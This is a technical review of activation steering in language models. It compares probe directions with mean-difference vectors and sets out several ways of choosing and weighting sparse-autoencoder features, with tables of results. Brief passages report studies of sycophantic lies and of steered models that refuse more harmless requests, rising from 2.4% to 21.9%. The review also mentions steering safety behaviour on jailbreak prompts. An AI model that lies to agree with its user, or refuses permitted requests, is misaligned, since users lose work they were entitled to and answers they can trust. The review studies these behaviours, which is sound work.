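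Sadeghi and Becker tested three instruction-tuned models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B, and edited each at a layer slightly before the middle. They studied truthfulness, using labelled answers from TruthfulQA, and sentiment, using 2,000 Yelp reviews. They scored each direction as a probe by its AUROC on held-out texts. To test steering on truthfulness, they measured the change in the log-likelihood of the correct answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, they cut each review after 24 words, added "Overall, the experience was", and measured the change in the odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

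They measured the side effect as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the model's next-token predictions with and without steering on 200 neutral sentences. The budget was the divergence that the mean difference caused at one modest strength, between 0.0013 and 0.0028 nats. They steered with each direction at six strengths and read its effect off the resulting curve at the point where the divergence equaled the budget. The steering was therefore gentle, and the side effects were matched only on neutral sentences. The ordering held for budgets from a quarter of the original to four times as large, and the best steering direction was always at 3τ or beyond.

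Steering worked best at a larger λ than reading did. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe was near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89 at the mean difference. The strongest steering came from directions with λ between 10τ and 316τ. The contrast is clearest in Gemma, where the mean difference barely separates true answers from false ones (AUROC 0.60) or positive reviews from negative ones (0.63), but steers both concepts.

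To check that this did not depend on the layer, Sadeghi and Becker repeated the measurements at ten depths in each model, for both concepts, with a shorter list of six directions. In 59 of the 60 combinations of model, concept and layer, the directions that steered best lay further towards the mean difference than those that read the concept best, though the ranges overlapped in four of the 59. The exception was truthfulness at layer 4 of Llama, where the mean difference did not steer at all.

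Simple geometry explains most of the result. If only the part of a push along Δμ changes the behaviour, then the effect of w_λ relative to the mean difference should be the cosine between w_λ and Δμ, multiplied by how much harder one can push along w_λ within the budget. At the probe end, the cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46 and the budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, so the predicted effect was smaller than that of the mean difference. This prediction correlated with the measured steering curves at 0.91 or more in all six cases.

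The mean difference was not always the best steering vector. For truthfulness, no direction at the main layer clearly beat it, and the direction at λ = τ had only 21–64% of its effect. For sentiment, an intermediate direction did better. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best λ on one half of the held-out data and tested it on the other half, where it had 27–56% more effect than the mean difference in the three models. The ridge formula suggests a possible reason. At λ = 100τ, the direction keeps 99% of Δμ's component along an axis of average variance, but only 9% along an axis with a thousand times that variance. An intermediate direction shrinks the components along the few axes with enormous variance and barely changes the rest, which helps if the high-variance axes add to the side effects without carrying the concept.

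The sentiment gain depended on the texts. In the main experiment, the probe read the first 120 words of a review, while the steering prompt had 24 words and the closing phrase. Sadeghi and Becker reran everything with directions computed from the steering prompts. For truthfulness, they used a single template for both reading and steering. Each cell below gives the result for the original texts, then for matched texts, relative to the mean difference.

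| Concept | Model | Effect of the λ = τ direction | Effect of the best λ, chosen on separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.21 / 0.29 | 1.01 / 1.04 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.25 / 0.19 | 1.10 / 1.08 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.64 / 1.30 | 1.07 / 1.87 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.76 / 0.22 | 1.31 / 1.03 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.79 / 0.34 | 1.56 / 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 1.00 / 0.54 | 1.27 / 0.99 |

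With matched texts, the sentiment gain vanished in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The λ = τ direction, which had steered sentiment nearly as well as the mean difference, now fell far behind it. Gemma's truthfulness ratios are large mostly because the mean difference's effect dropped from 0.56 to 0.19 nats without the instruction in the prompt. The separation between reading and steering remained in all six cases. The size of the gain from an intermediate direction is much less dependable, and getting that gain would require tuning λ for the specific model, layer and prompts.

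Sadeghi and Becker also transferred directions from one model to another, which gives separate evidence that probes and steering vectors are different kinds of object. They fitted linear maps between the hidden states of each pair of models on neutral text. A steering vector is a displacement, so it goes through the map from the source model to the target. A probe is a rule for scoring hidden states, so it has to go through the transpose of the map from the target to the source. Probes sent into Gemma through the steering map reached at most 17% of the above-chance performance of Gemma's own probe, compared with 86–91% through the correct map. With the correct maps, probes reached 81–91% of the target probe's above-chance performance, and mean differences reached 44–93% of the target's own steering effect. These two ranges are only roughly comparable, because AUROC saturates near 1 and the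 maps fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text.

### Probes that agree with the mean difference

The direction fitted by a probe and the difference between the class means are sometimes nearly the same. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, steered Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B towards honesty and compassion. For each trait, they used 50 scenarios with responses the model wrote under opposite system prompts, and fitted a logistic regression to the hidden states averaged over each response. For compassion, the cosine similarity between the fitted direction and the mean difference, averaged across layers, was 0.99 on Llama and 0.98 on Qwen. For honesty on Llama, it was 0.94. When the two directions are this similar, the choice between them can make little difference.

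Honesty on Qwen was the exception, with a cosine of 0.80, which leaves 60% of the fitted direction's length perpendicular to the mean difference. The honest and dishonest responses overlapped more there, and Herbster and colleagues explain that the boundary then rotates to classify the difficult cases. They suggest that logistic regression may be better when the groups are hard to separate. Sadeghi and Becker's results give a reason to doubt this for steering, since a rotation that improved classification weakened their steering vectors. The cosine can't show which direction steers better, because it doesn't measure how either one affects the output.

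Herbster and colleagues value the probe mainly for something the mean difference lacks, a threshold. One of their methods leaves a token alone if its score along the fitted direction is above the threshold m, and otherwise moves the score to a target value t:

h′ = h + (t − w · h) w, if w · h < m

where w has length 1. With m = 0 and t = 3, a token scoring −2 gets a push of 5 and a token scoring 1 gets none. Another method reflects low-scoring tokens across the threshold, so that tokens just below it barely move. Both recovered honesty and compassion under a malicious system prompt, as adding a fixed vector everywhere also did, but they preserved general capabilities better and repeated less text in long conversations.

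This suggests using the probe to choose when to steer and another direction to do the steering. Sadeghi and Becker tested this approach on 4,000 factual questions by steering models towards saying "I don't know". Steering with the mean difference raised abstention by 18 to 44 percentage points on wrong answers that the model gave inconsistently, and by 2 to 5 points on wrong answers that it repeated. It also made the models abstain on some questions that they had answered correctly. Steering only the questions that a probe flagged cut these unwanted abstentions from 7 points to 2 on Llama and from 3 to 0.8 on Qwen, while keeping 65% and 84% of the benefit. On Gemma they were under one point even without the probe. The probe may not be the best way to choose the questions, since on Llama a simple threshold on the uncertainty of the first answer token kept 90% of the benefit with slightly more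 unwanted abstentions.

### Steering from a probe without a steering vector

*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (Miao, Cho and Ungar, 2026) uses a probe to correct a model's answers to multiple-choice questions. For each answer option, the method averages the hidden states over the option's tokens and trains a probe to predict the gap between the target probability (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others) and the one the model assigns. At run time, it adds the predicted gaps to the model's probabilities. If the model gives four options 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the probe predicts gaps of −0.2, 0.3, −0.1 and 0, the corrected probabilities are 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, and the answer changes from the first option to the second.

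On three models with about 7 billion parameters, this improved accuracy by 10% on average and halved the calibration error, the mismatch between a model's confidence and how often it is right. DeepSeek-7B's accuracy rose from 55.7% to 73.1% on the reading test RACE and from 50.8% to 54.0% on the general knowledge test MMLU. The probe was a small neural network, though Miao and colleagues report that its architecture made little difference. They also steered DeepSeek-7B with the top 128 SAE features, ranked by their individual effects, which lowered accuracy slightly.

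CORAL never edits the hidden state, although Miao and colleagues call it steering. The model runs as usual, and the probe corrects its output. CORAL is good evidence that hidden states contain information about correctness that the model's answers leave out. It provides little evidence about whether adding the probe's direction to the hidden state would improve those answers. It also needs a fixed list of options, so it can't be applied directly to open-ended text.

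### A truth direction that reads well and steers badly

A probe's success on many kinds of text doesn't make it a better steering vector either. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied truth in definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgments, along with lies that a model tells to agree with its user. Probes trained on one of the first five domains worked on the other four but failed on the sycophantic lies. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them. On Llama-3.3-70B, the first direction trained this way classified each domain with an accuracy between 0.85 and 1.00.

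To separate general directions from domain-specific ones, researchers trained a probe on all domains, projected its direction out of the hidden states, and trained another on what remained. After removing several general directions this way, they trained probes on single domains. The resulting directions predicted the concept well in their own domain but at about chance in the others.

Ying and colleagues then steered Llama-3.1-8B with one general direction and 14 specific ones on 1,024 factual questions. They measured how much each direction widened the gap in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name. The specific directions widened it by 0.05 on average, and the general direction narrowed it by 0.07. On the questions where the model already favoured the correct answer most strongly, the changes were about +0.10 and −0.11.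 These effects are small and come from one layer of one model at a single strength, without matched side effects. Ying and colleagues say the interventions change the model's confidence rather than reliably flipping its answers.

This comparison shows that the texts used to train a probe matter. It doesn't compare probes with mean differences, because all of these directions came from probes. Ying and colleagues think the general direction mixes factual truth with variation related to sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophantic lies did even more harm on the factual questions. They also suggest that a general direction may be a blend of specific ones, and that only the specific ones influence the output. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between representing a concept and using it. For example, a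 model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender without basing its decision on it. A probe can find such a concept, but pushing along its direction need not change the decision.

Ying and colleagues found that the ordinary cosine similarity between two probes explained 56% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one domain worked on another. A version that weights each direction by how much the hidden states vary along it explained 98%. A probe's components in directions where the hidden states barely vary have little effect on reading, so a good reading score does little to constrain them. They still have their full effect in steering, which moves the hidden state along all of the probe's components.

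If the earlier example had a third coordinate that was 0 for every text, the directions (1, −1, 0) and (1, −1, 5) would give identical scores on all the data, although their cosine similarity is only 0.27. Steering with the second direction would put 96% of the push's length into the unused coordinate. A penalty on the length of w would remove that component. In directions where the data vary only slightly, a light penalty can let chance differences between the groups affect the weights, and the probe may still classify almost perfectly.

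## Weighting sparse autoencoder features by when they fire

An SAE lets a researcher build the steering vector from a chosen list of features and leave the other directions out. Several rules for choosing the features and their weights are purely observational. They can disagree badly about the same features, as three invented ones show. Suppose a researcher collects two groups of examples of equal size, one with the property and one without, and records this:

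| Feature | Mean activation, with / without | Variance in each group | Correlation with the property | Firing rate, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 / 6 | 16 | 0.45 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| B | 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.90 / 0.30 |
| C | 5 / 2 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.98 / 0.98 |

The firing rate is the share of examples on which the activation is above zero. The correlation is computed from the other columns as (Δz/2) / √(V + Δz²/4), where Δz is the difference between the two means and V is the variance in each group. For C, this gives 1.5/√3.25.

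### The largest differences in mean activation

The simplest rule starts from the weights Δzᵢ into which an SAE decomposes the mean difference, and keeps only some of them:

v ∝ sum over the kept features of Δzᵢ dᵢ

The researcher keeps the k₊ features with the largest Δzᵢ and the k₋ features with the most negative Δzᵢ, then scales v to length 1. In the example, the weights are 4 for A, 0.4 for B and 3 for C, so a researcher keeping two features drops B. The rule needs only two groups of texts. Feature-guided activation additions start from a similar contrast but add a fitting step.

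Other methods change the weights or the filter. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) takes the k features with the largest positive Δzᵢ and adds their decoder directions with equal weights, so A and C would count the same. It leaves out features that fire less often when the behaviour is present, and suppresses a behaviour by making the strength negative. Its experiments hold this direction fixed and vary which tokens receive it, so they don't test the weighting. *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)* (2026), which steers robot-control models, uses an SAE-based vector as a baseline. The baseline drops features that fire rarely or that fire similarly in successful and failed episodes, and keeps all the rest, weighted by Δzᵢ.

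A large Δzᵢ may only mean that the feature has large activations. A's difference of 4 is one standard deviation, while C's difference of 3 is three standard deviations. *Look Before You Steer* avoids this problem by ignoring activation size and ranking features by the difference in firing rate. It counts a feature as active on a prompt if it fires on any token, and keeps the top 300 features. By this measure, B scores 0.6, and A and C score 0. The method then tests the remaining features by intervention, clamping each one and discarding those that hardly change the model's next-token predictions.

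### Scaling up the features that separate the groups

A different way to allow for spread is to divide by it. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, score each feature by

sᵢ = |Δzᵢ| / (variance with the property + variance without it)

In the example, B scores 5, C scores 1.5 and A scores 0.125, the reverse of their order by mean difference. Some of that reversal comes from the units. Variance grows with the square of the activations, so the score favours features that fire weakly. Dividing Δzᵢ by the standard deviation instead would give 3 for C, 2 for B and 1 for A.

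The method, called SDCV, takes the k features with the highest scores and multiplies their activations by a factor m in every example. It leaves the other activations alone, decodes, and adds the reconstruction error back. The researcher then computes a mean difference, or fits a logistic regression, on the rebuilt hidden states. For the mean difference the whole procedure reduces to one line, because each rebuilt state is h plus (m − 1) times the selected part:

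v = Δh + (m − 1) × (sum over the selected features of Δzᵢ dᵢ)

Here Δh is the ordinary mean difference. A selected feature gets the weight mΔzᵢ, an unselected one keeps Δzᵢ, and the SAE's error stays in the vector. The score ignores sign but the weight keeps it, so a selected feature that fires more when the property is absent gets a large negative weight. Despite the "denoising" in its name, the method removes nothing and only reduces the unselected part's share of the vector. If k = 1, only B is selected because it has the top score. The weights of A, B and C are then 4, 4 and 3 with m = 10, and 4, 40 and 3 with m = 100.

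Zhao and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B at layer 25 and Gemma-2-2B at layer 20, using hidden states from the last token of each training text. The success rate is the increase, in percentage points, in the share of 50 test prompts whose answers GPT-4.1 mini judged to show the wanted property. Each cell gives the rate without SDCV, then with it.

| Concept | Llama, probe | Llama, mean difference | Gemma, probe | Gemma, mean difference |
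|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 10 / 22 | 18 / 24 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 2 |
| Corrigibility | 6 / 20 | 28 / 30 | 2 / 6 | 6 / 8 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 14 / 18 | 12 / 18 | 10 / 24 | 10 / 14 |
| Positive product reviews | 18 / 22 | 38 / 44 | 6 / 8 | 12 / 12 |
| Left-leaning political text | 12 / 22 | 20 / 36 | 16 / 16 | 16 / 16 |
| Positive tweets | −2 / 8 | −2 / 2 | 6 / 8 | 10 / 8 |

The SDCV paper reports gains of 4–16% across the six concepts. This holds on Llama except for corrigibility with the mean difference, where the gain was 2 points. On Gemma, the mean difference gained 1 point on average. One prompt out of 50 is worth 2 points, so several of these gains amount to one or two prompts. SDCV also had more settings to tune. On Llama, the search covered seven values of k, from 50 to 50,000, and five of m, from 10 to 100, and the best m varied irregularly with k. The quality check,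 a topic-relevance score, is averaged only over the answers that succeeded. The probe gains on Llama, which average 9 points, are the most convincing.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the reverse on three concepts, amplifying features outside the top k. Success usually fell as the amplification grew, which supports the idea that the unselected features carry noise. In some cases it didn't fall, perhaps because an SAE can spread one concept over many features, some of which were outside the top k.

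### Correlation with success

Both of these rules need texts that somebody has sorted in advance. Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, let the model sort its own. The model answers a few thousand prompts, and each answer gets a score y, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. For every feature they take the highest activation over the tokens the model generated and correlate it with y:

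rᵢ = Cov(zᵢ, y) / √(Var(zᵢ) Var(y))

The features with the highest positive correlation enter the sum. The weight comes from a separate calculation:

wᵢ = mean activation of feature i on the successful answers

If the successful answers are the examples with the property, the features rank C, B, A, a third ranking from the same table. C gets a weight of 5, compared with 3 under the mean-difference rule. The failures affect which features the method selects but not their weights. A feature that averages 5 on successes and 4.9 on failures would also get a weight of 5 if its correlation were high enough for the method to select it.

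The method covers every layer except the first. One version uses the best feature in the whole model. A second uses the best feature from each layer, for a total of 25 on Gemma-2 2B. A third starts with the second version's features and keeps only those that raise accuracy on validation questions when added alone. This pruning step is interventional, but it tests each feature separately, so it doesn't show whether the features still help when combined.

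With the best feature from each layer, Gemma-2 2B's accuracy changed as follows. The figures are averages over five random seeds, or three for the mathematics test.

| Test | Unsteered | CorrSteer | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 52.2 | 55.5 | 55.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, ten options) | 30.4 | 30.9 | 28.0 |
| BBQ (social bias, ambiguous questions) | 59.5 | 62.1 | 62.4 |
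| HarmBench (refusing harmful requests) | 46.6 | 73.8 | 43.1 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 54.4 | 40.3 | not reported |

The pruned version scored higher on the ambiguous bias questions, at 66.0%, and lost only about one point on GSM8K. The largest gain was 27 points on HarmBench, but the feature selection used only 108 samples and the result varied by 9 points between seeds. On Llama-3.1 8B, the HarmBench score rose from 0.7% to 17.9%, and the MMLU score rose by 0.3 points.

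Some of the MMLU gain on Gemma may come from getting the model to answer in the right format. The unsteered model often writes something other than one of the four option letters. When Cho and colleagues forced it to choose a letter, it scored 55.4%, against 56.3% for the steered model on the same seed. Steering with only the features unrelated to formatting kept 89% of the gain, but pushing the model towards medical or mathematical features could also make it answer with a letter. Steering reached nearly the same accuracy as fine-tuning while changing far fewer MMLU answers (879 against 2,724), and 21% of its changes were for the worse, against 41% for fine-tuning.

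In a sweep of steering strength on one seed, the normal setting raised refusals on HarmBench from 46.4% to 60.4%, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 2.4% to 21.9%. Cho and colleagues call over-refusal low, but the overall score they cite also gives credit for refusing unsafe prompts, so it can stay flat while the model refuses more harmless ones.

CorrSteer discards features with a negative correlation. If C's two means were swapped, SDCV would give it the same score and a negative weight, but CorrSteer would drop it. Cho and colleagues tested subtracting such features and found that subtracting them one at a time made almost no difference. Subtracting one in every layer cut accuracy on the unambiguous bias questions from 75.4% to 12.2%. These features tend to fire on failures and not on successes, so on many tokens there is nothing to subtract, and subtracting a fixed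 amount only moves the hidden state away from its usual values. The test is evidence against constant subtraction at many layers at once, and weaker evidence against negative weights in a single-layer sum.

As a control, steering with one random feature at each of 25 layers reduced MMLU accuracy to 6%. Feature selection clearly matters, though this control is easy to beat.

### Moving firing rates toward a target

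Morise's method, DESSIRT, uses only whether each feature fires. It needs a target set of texts that show the property, an anchor set that represents the model before steering, and a reference set of ordinary text. For one feature with firing rates p and q in two sets, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

This is how much we learn about which set a text came from by seeing whether the feature fired. It is 0 bits for A and C, which fire at the same rate in each set, and 0.30 bits for B. The weights should minimize the objective J, which is the sum of the divergences between the anchor and the target over all features.

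To do that, Morise has to predict how adding a vector changes the firing rates. The method passes the vector through the SAE's own encoder and assumes that the log-odds of a feature firing move in proportion to the result. Expanding J to second order in the list of weights w then gives a quadratic,

J(w) ≈ constant + t · w + ½ w · Qw

where t and Q depend only on the firing rates and the SAE's parameters. For a chosen set S of features the best weights are w_S = −Q_SS⁻¹ t_S, of either sign. The feature that joins S at each step is the one that promises the largest drop in J. The model never runs with the vector in place, so the weights are still observational, although the calculation imitates an intervention inside the SAE.

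Feature B shows why the method also needs a limit on deviation from the reference texts. Suppose its direction overlaps with no other feature and each unit of weight raises its log-odds of firing by 1. Moving its rate from 0.3 to 0.9 then takes a weight of about 3, but the quadratic has its minimum at about 20, because the curve it approximates is almost straight at a rate of 0.3. Morise tunes the vector's overall strength afterwards, but that wouldn't stop one such weight from swamping the rest of the sum. Morise therefore estimates deviation from the reference texts with the same kind of quadratic and excludes any candidate whose estimated deviation is above a fixed limit, set at 10 or 30 in the experiments. The limit applies only when a feature is added, so the finished vector can exceed it.

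A and C would get no weight on their own, because their firing rates already match the target. They could still enter the sum if their directions overlapped with those of features whose rates need to change. Something similar happened in a safety experiment with a simpler version of the method that uses only the slope t. Many of the features this version ranked highly fired about equally often in harmful and harmless responses, while SDCV's score picked features with very unequal rates. Four of the simpler version's top ten features fired on dangerous content or on phrases of compliance and refusal, and the other six fired on conversational phrases such as "Thank you for sharing". With ten features, the simpler version had the best overall safety scores of the steering methods Morise compared on 100 jailbreak prompts.

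The main experiment asked a model to write one question about a debate topic and used steering to control the question's type, such as a question about evidence or about alternatives. Morise collected 10,000 to 16,000 example questions for each of seven types and used all seven sets together as the ordinary text. Another language model then classified the questions written for 200 new topics. On Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, steered at layer 16, DESSIRT beat Morise's implementation of SDCV on six of the seven types. When steering toward evidence questions, 85% of DESSIRT's questions had the right type, compared with 49% of SDCV's. The figures were 90% and 57% for alternatives, but 50% and 73% for scope, the one type where SDCV did better.

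The margin was smaller on Gemma-2-9B-IT with 100 features. Averaged over the seven types, DESSIRT reached 86.5% and SDCV 85.8% at layer 20. At layer 31 they reached 94.6% and 88.4%, and three quarters of that gap came from the questions of scope. Naming the type in the prompt gave 82.0%. All the steered results meet Morise's minimum rating for fluency and format, so the comparison holds one kind of side effect roughly constant.

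### Bringing in the neighbours of top features

All of these rules except DESSIRT score each feature separately. This is risky because an SAE tends to split one concept into several similar features, and some may score well while others score poorly. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, looked for signs of this problem on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B. As they raised the number of features from 100 to 1,500, success rose quickly, then levelled off or fell. They also tested sets of 100 features that combined the top 50 with 50 drawn at random from ranks 50 to 150. Some of the 32 random draws beat the top 100, so the ranking had missed better combinations.

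Their method works on top of any scoring rule. To choose k features, it takes the 2k with the highest scores as a pool and goes down the list from the top. Each feature it reaches becomes a core feature and brings along its β nearest neighbours in the pool, meaning those whose directions have the highest cosine similarity with its own. It stops when it has k features. With k = 100 and β = 4, about 20 are core features and 80 are neighbours. The weights are

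wᵢ = ± (mean activation in the group where feature i fires more) × (similarity)

with a plus sign for features that fire more with the property and a minus sign for the others. The similarity factor is 1 for a core feature and, for a neighbour, its highest cosine similarity with any core feature.

Ranking by mean difference with k = 2 selects A and C in the example. Suppose B's direction has a cosine of 0.6 with A's, while C's has a cosine of only 0.1 with A's. With β = 1, the method selects A and B instead, with weights of 10 and 0.3. It selects B because B's direction is similar to A's, but B adds very little to the vector.

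Liu and colleagues added the method to four scoring rules: mean activation difference, firing-rate difference, the two combined, and mutual information with the model's behaviour. They tested it on following the supplied context when it contradicts what the model has memorised, producing positive sentiment, and avoiding toxic text. On the two models, success rose in all 24 comparisons, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points and by 1.4 on average, with fluency almost unchanged. Seventeen of these gains were significant at a lenient threshold (p < 0.1). On Gemma-3-12B, success rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by about 1 point on average. These gains are consistent but small compared with the differences between scoring rules. On Llama-2-7B, for example, the sentiment success rate was 45% with the combined rule and 66% with mutual information.

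On Gemma-2-2B's toxicity task, filling the remaining places with random features from the pool instead of neighbours did worse than the plain top k, so choosing features by similarity helped. However, poor core features bring in poor neighbours. For the same task, one of the five features with the largest mean differences fires on medical test results, and its two nearest neighbours fire on punctuation marks and the names of notable people.

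## Weighting features by testing what they do

All the rules so far score a feature by the texts it fires on. A researcher can instead edit the feature and see how the model's output changes. This is closer to what steering does, but it takes far more model runs, and every kind of edit can miss features that steer well.

### The tests and their cost

As before, F(h) is the output of interest. A feature has direction d, activation z on the current prompt, and activation z* on another prompt. Besides the runs in the table, each test needs one ordinary run per prompt to compute F(h).

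| Test | Effect | Further model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | F(h − zd) − F(h) | one per feature and prompt |
| Patching | F(h + (z* − z)d) − F(h) | one per feature and prompt, plus one per prompt to record z* |
| Steering | F(h + αd) − F(h) | one per feature, prompt and strength |
| Attribution | (z* − z) d · ∇F(h) | one forward and one backward run per prompt, for all features together |
| Integrated gradients | (z* − z) d · (average of ∇F at T points between the two states) | about T forward and T backward runs per prompt, for all features together |

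Steering with each of the 16,384 features in a small Gemma Scope SAE, at one strength on 100 prompts, takes about 1.6 million runs. Attribution covers the same features with 200 forward runs and 100 backward runs. Ablation takes fewer runs than steering but more than attribution, because ablating a feature that doesn't fire on a prompt has no effect, and usually only ten to a few hundred features fire on a token. If the outcome is a written answer, every test needs one run per token of the answer, and often a judge as well.

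The gradient used for attribution has to pass through the SAE, which isn't part of the model. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) solves this by replacing the hidden state h with h + ĥ − stop(ĥ), where stop(ĥ) equals ĥ but is treated as a constant when the gradient is computed. Because ĥ and stop(ĥ) cancel, the SAE doesn't change the model's output, but the gradient still reaches the feature activations.

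When ablating a feature, an experimenter can add back the SAE's reconstruction error, as in clamping, so that the error doesn't affect the measurement. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) instead compares each edited run with one that encodes and decodes the activations without an edit.

### Filters, signs and weights from a measured effect

The simplest way to use measured effects is to drop features whose effect is too small and weight the rest by some other rule, such as the difference in mean activation. The effect can also determine the sign of the weight. A feature should get a positive weight if ablating it makes the wanted behaviour rarer, and a negative weight if ablating it makes the behaviour more common.

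Turning the effect into a weight takes one more piece of information, the side effect. Suppose each unit of feature i raises F by eᵢ, and the side effect of a weight wᵢ is cᵢwᵢ², since measures such as the Kullback–Leibler divergence grow roughly with the square of a small push. If the features' effects and side effects simply add up, the weights that raise F the most for a given total side effect are

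wᵢ ∝ eᵢ / cᵢ

A feature with e = 0.4 and c = 0.1 gets a weight of 4, and one with e = 0.2 and c = 0.01 gets a weight of 20. The weaker feature gets five times the weight because it does much less damage. If all features do equal damage, the weights are proportional to the effects. Most of the experiments below use the effect only as a filter, so they don't test this formula.

### When either of two features is enough

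Ablation fails when the model needs only one of several features. Suppose a behaviour depends on two features through F = min(1, z₁ + z₂), so that either of them at 1 produces it in full. On prompt X both activations are 1, and on prompt Y both are 0. The features are equally important, but the tests disagree about how important that is:

| Test of feature 1 | Effect |
|---|---|
| Ablate it on X | 0 |
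| Ablate both features on X | −1 |
| Patch its activation from X into Y | +1 |
| Add one unit of it on Y | +1 |
| Subtract two units of it on X | −1 |
| Attribution, with the gradient taken on X | 0 |
| Attribution, with the gradient taken on Y | 1 |
| Integrated gradients from Y to X | 0.5 |

Ranking features by ablation would discard both, although adding either one produces the whole behaviour. The gradient on X is also 0, because the output has already reached its maximum there and small steps don't change it. The gradient on Y gives each feature an attribution of 1, for a total of 2, but going from Y to X changes the output by only 1. Both gradients are misleading because a gradient describes the effect of small steps, and the change between X and Y is large. Integrated gradients give the right total by taking many small steps from Y to X.

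Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Many Are My Names*, while studying the features that distinguish Gemma-3-4B's default assistant from the characters it plays. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed a behaviour they already knew was tied to it. They explain that an SAE can split one concept over several features, and that the model can recover the same information from other tokens. They therefore steered with each feature at plus and minus twice its peak activation. A positive push adds signal, so other features that carry the same concept can't mask its effect. Ablation only removes what the feature itself contributes, while a negative push can go further, as subtracting two units does in the table.

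Steering with a feature in both directions also reveals effects that a one-way test would miss. Some features that made the text more literary when added made the model fall back into its assistant style when subtracted.

Steering can also miss features that matter, though. If a behaviour needs both features, say F = max(0, z₁ + z₂ − 1), ablating either one on X removes the behaviour, but adding one unit of either on Y does nothing. For this reason, *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats the two tests as complementary. Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, and removing it gives evidence about whether it is necessary. The paper's method removes more than ablating a feature does, because it deletes everything in the hidden state along the chosen directions, including what other features contributed.

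Later layers can also compensate for an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer in DeepMind's Chinchilla 7B increases the effect of another. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) traces such compensation to couplings already present in the intact model. It also treats the replacement value as a dose. If a feature's activation is 8 and its dataset average is 6, ablating to zero moves the hidden state by 8 units and ablating to the mean moves it by 2, so the two ablations can lead to different conclusions about whether the feature matters.

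All this makes a null result hard to interpret. Miao and colleagues ablated SAE features one at a time, found negligible effects on whether the model answered correctly, and concluded that the model spreads correctness over many features. They may well be right, but the result would be the same if the model had just a few redundant features, each sufficient alone.

### Wrong signs and random directions

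Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, reports a sign error that hid a real effect. Bal trained SAEs on a toy model whose true features are known, and matched each feature to the SAE direction with the largest absolute cosine similarity. Ignoring the sign is sensible for matching, since a direction and its negative fit equally well, but the first version of the steering test also ignored it and always pushed in the positive direction. In one sanity check, the matched direction pointed opposite to the feature, with a weight of −0.82, so the push drove the output below zero. The toy model's last step sets negative values to zero, so the measured effect was exactly 0.0.

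Correcting the sign revealed that steering can strongly affect a feature whose ablation effect is zero. Two features of the toy model can share one axis and point in opposite directions along it. The SAE learned a single direction for both, and because SAE activations can't be negative, it fired for only one of them. For the other feature, the ablation effect was exactly zero because there was nothing to remove. But steering with the correct negative sign moved that feature's output between 143 and 310 times as much as it moved the other outputs on average. Bal found five such pairs across two SAEs, all in one small synthetic setting. Recording how often a feature fires along with its ablation effect is a simple safeguard that also works for real models, because a zero can mean that the feature doesn't matter or that it was never active.

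Steering tests can also find effects too easily. Danilov and colleagues ran their steering test on 50 random directions per layer, with sizes matched to the real features. A direction passed if the judge found the same effect in at least 10 of 12 generations for at least two combinations of prompt type and sign. At the three layers, 72%, 60% and 40% of the directions passed.

The random directions that passed had less coherent effects. Between 69% and 85% of them had no clear effect in most conditions, compared with 21–26% of the features that Danilov and colleagues selected. Several features brought out assistant behaviour, but no random direction did. So a steering effect is evidence for a feature only when random directions of the same size don't produce it.

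### Features that read and features that write

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, proposed a steering test that is cheap enough to run on many features. It starts by multiplying the feature's decoder direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn its final hidden state into token scores, after a normalisation step. The 20 tokens with the highest scores are the ones the feature should promote. The experimenter then runs the model on a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and raises the feature's activation by ten times the largest activation of any feature on that prompt. For the best-ranked of the 20 tokens, let p be its probability, r its rank and V the size of the vocabulary. Then

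P = (1 − r/V) p

output score = P with steering − P without steering

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so the bracketed term is above 0.99 for any token in the top thousand, and the score is close to the rise in the token's probability. The unsteered value is nearly zero on a neutral prompt, so one run per feature is enough. Arad and colleagues report six seconds per feature on one graphics card, which comes to about 27 hours for 16,384 features.

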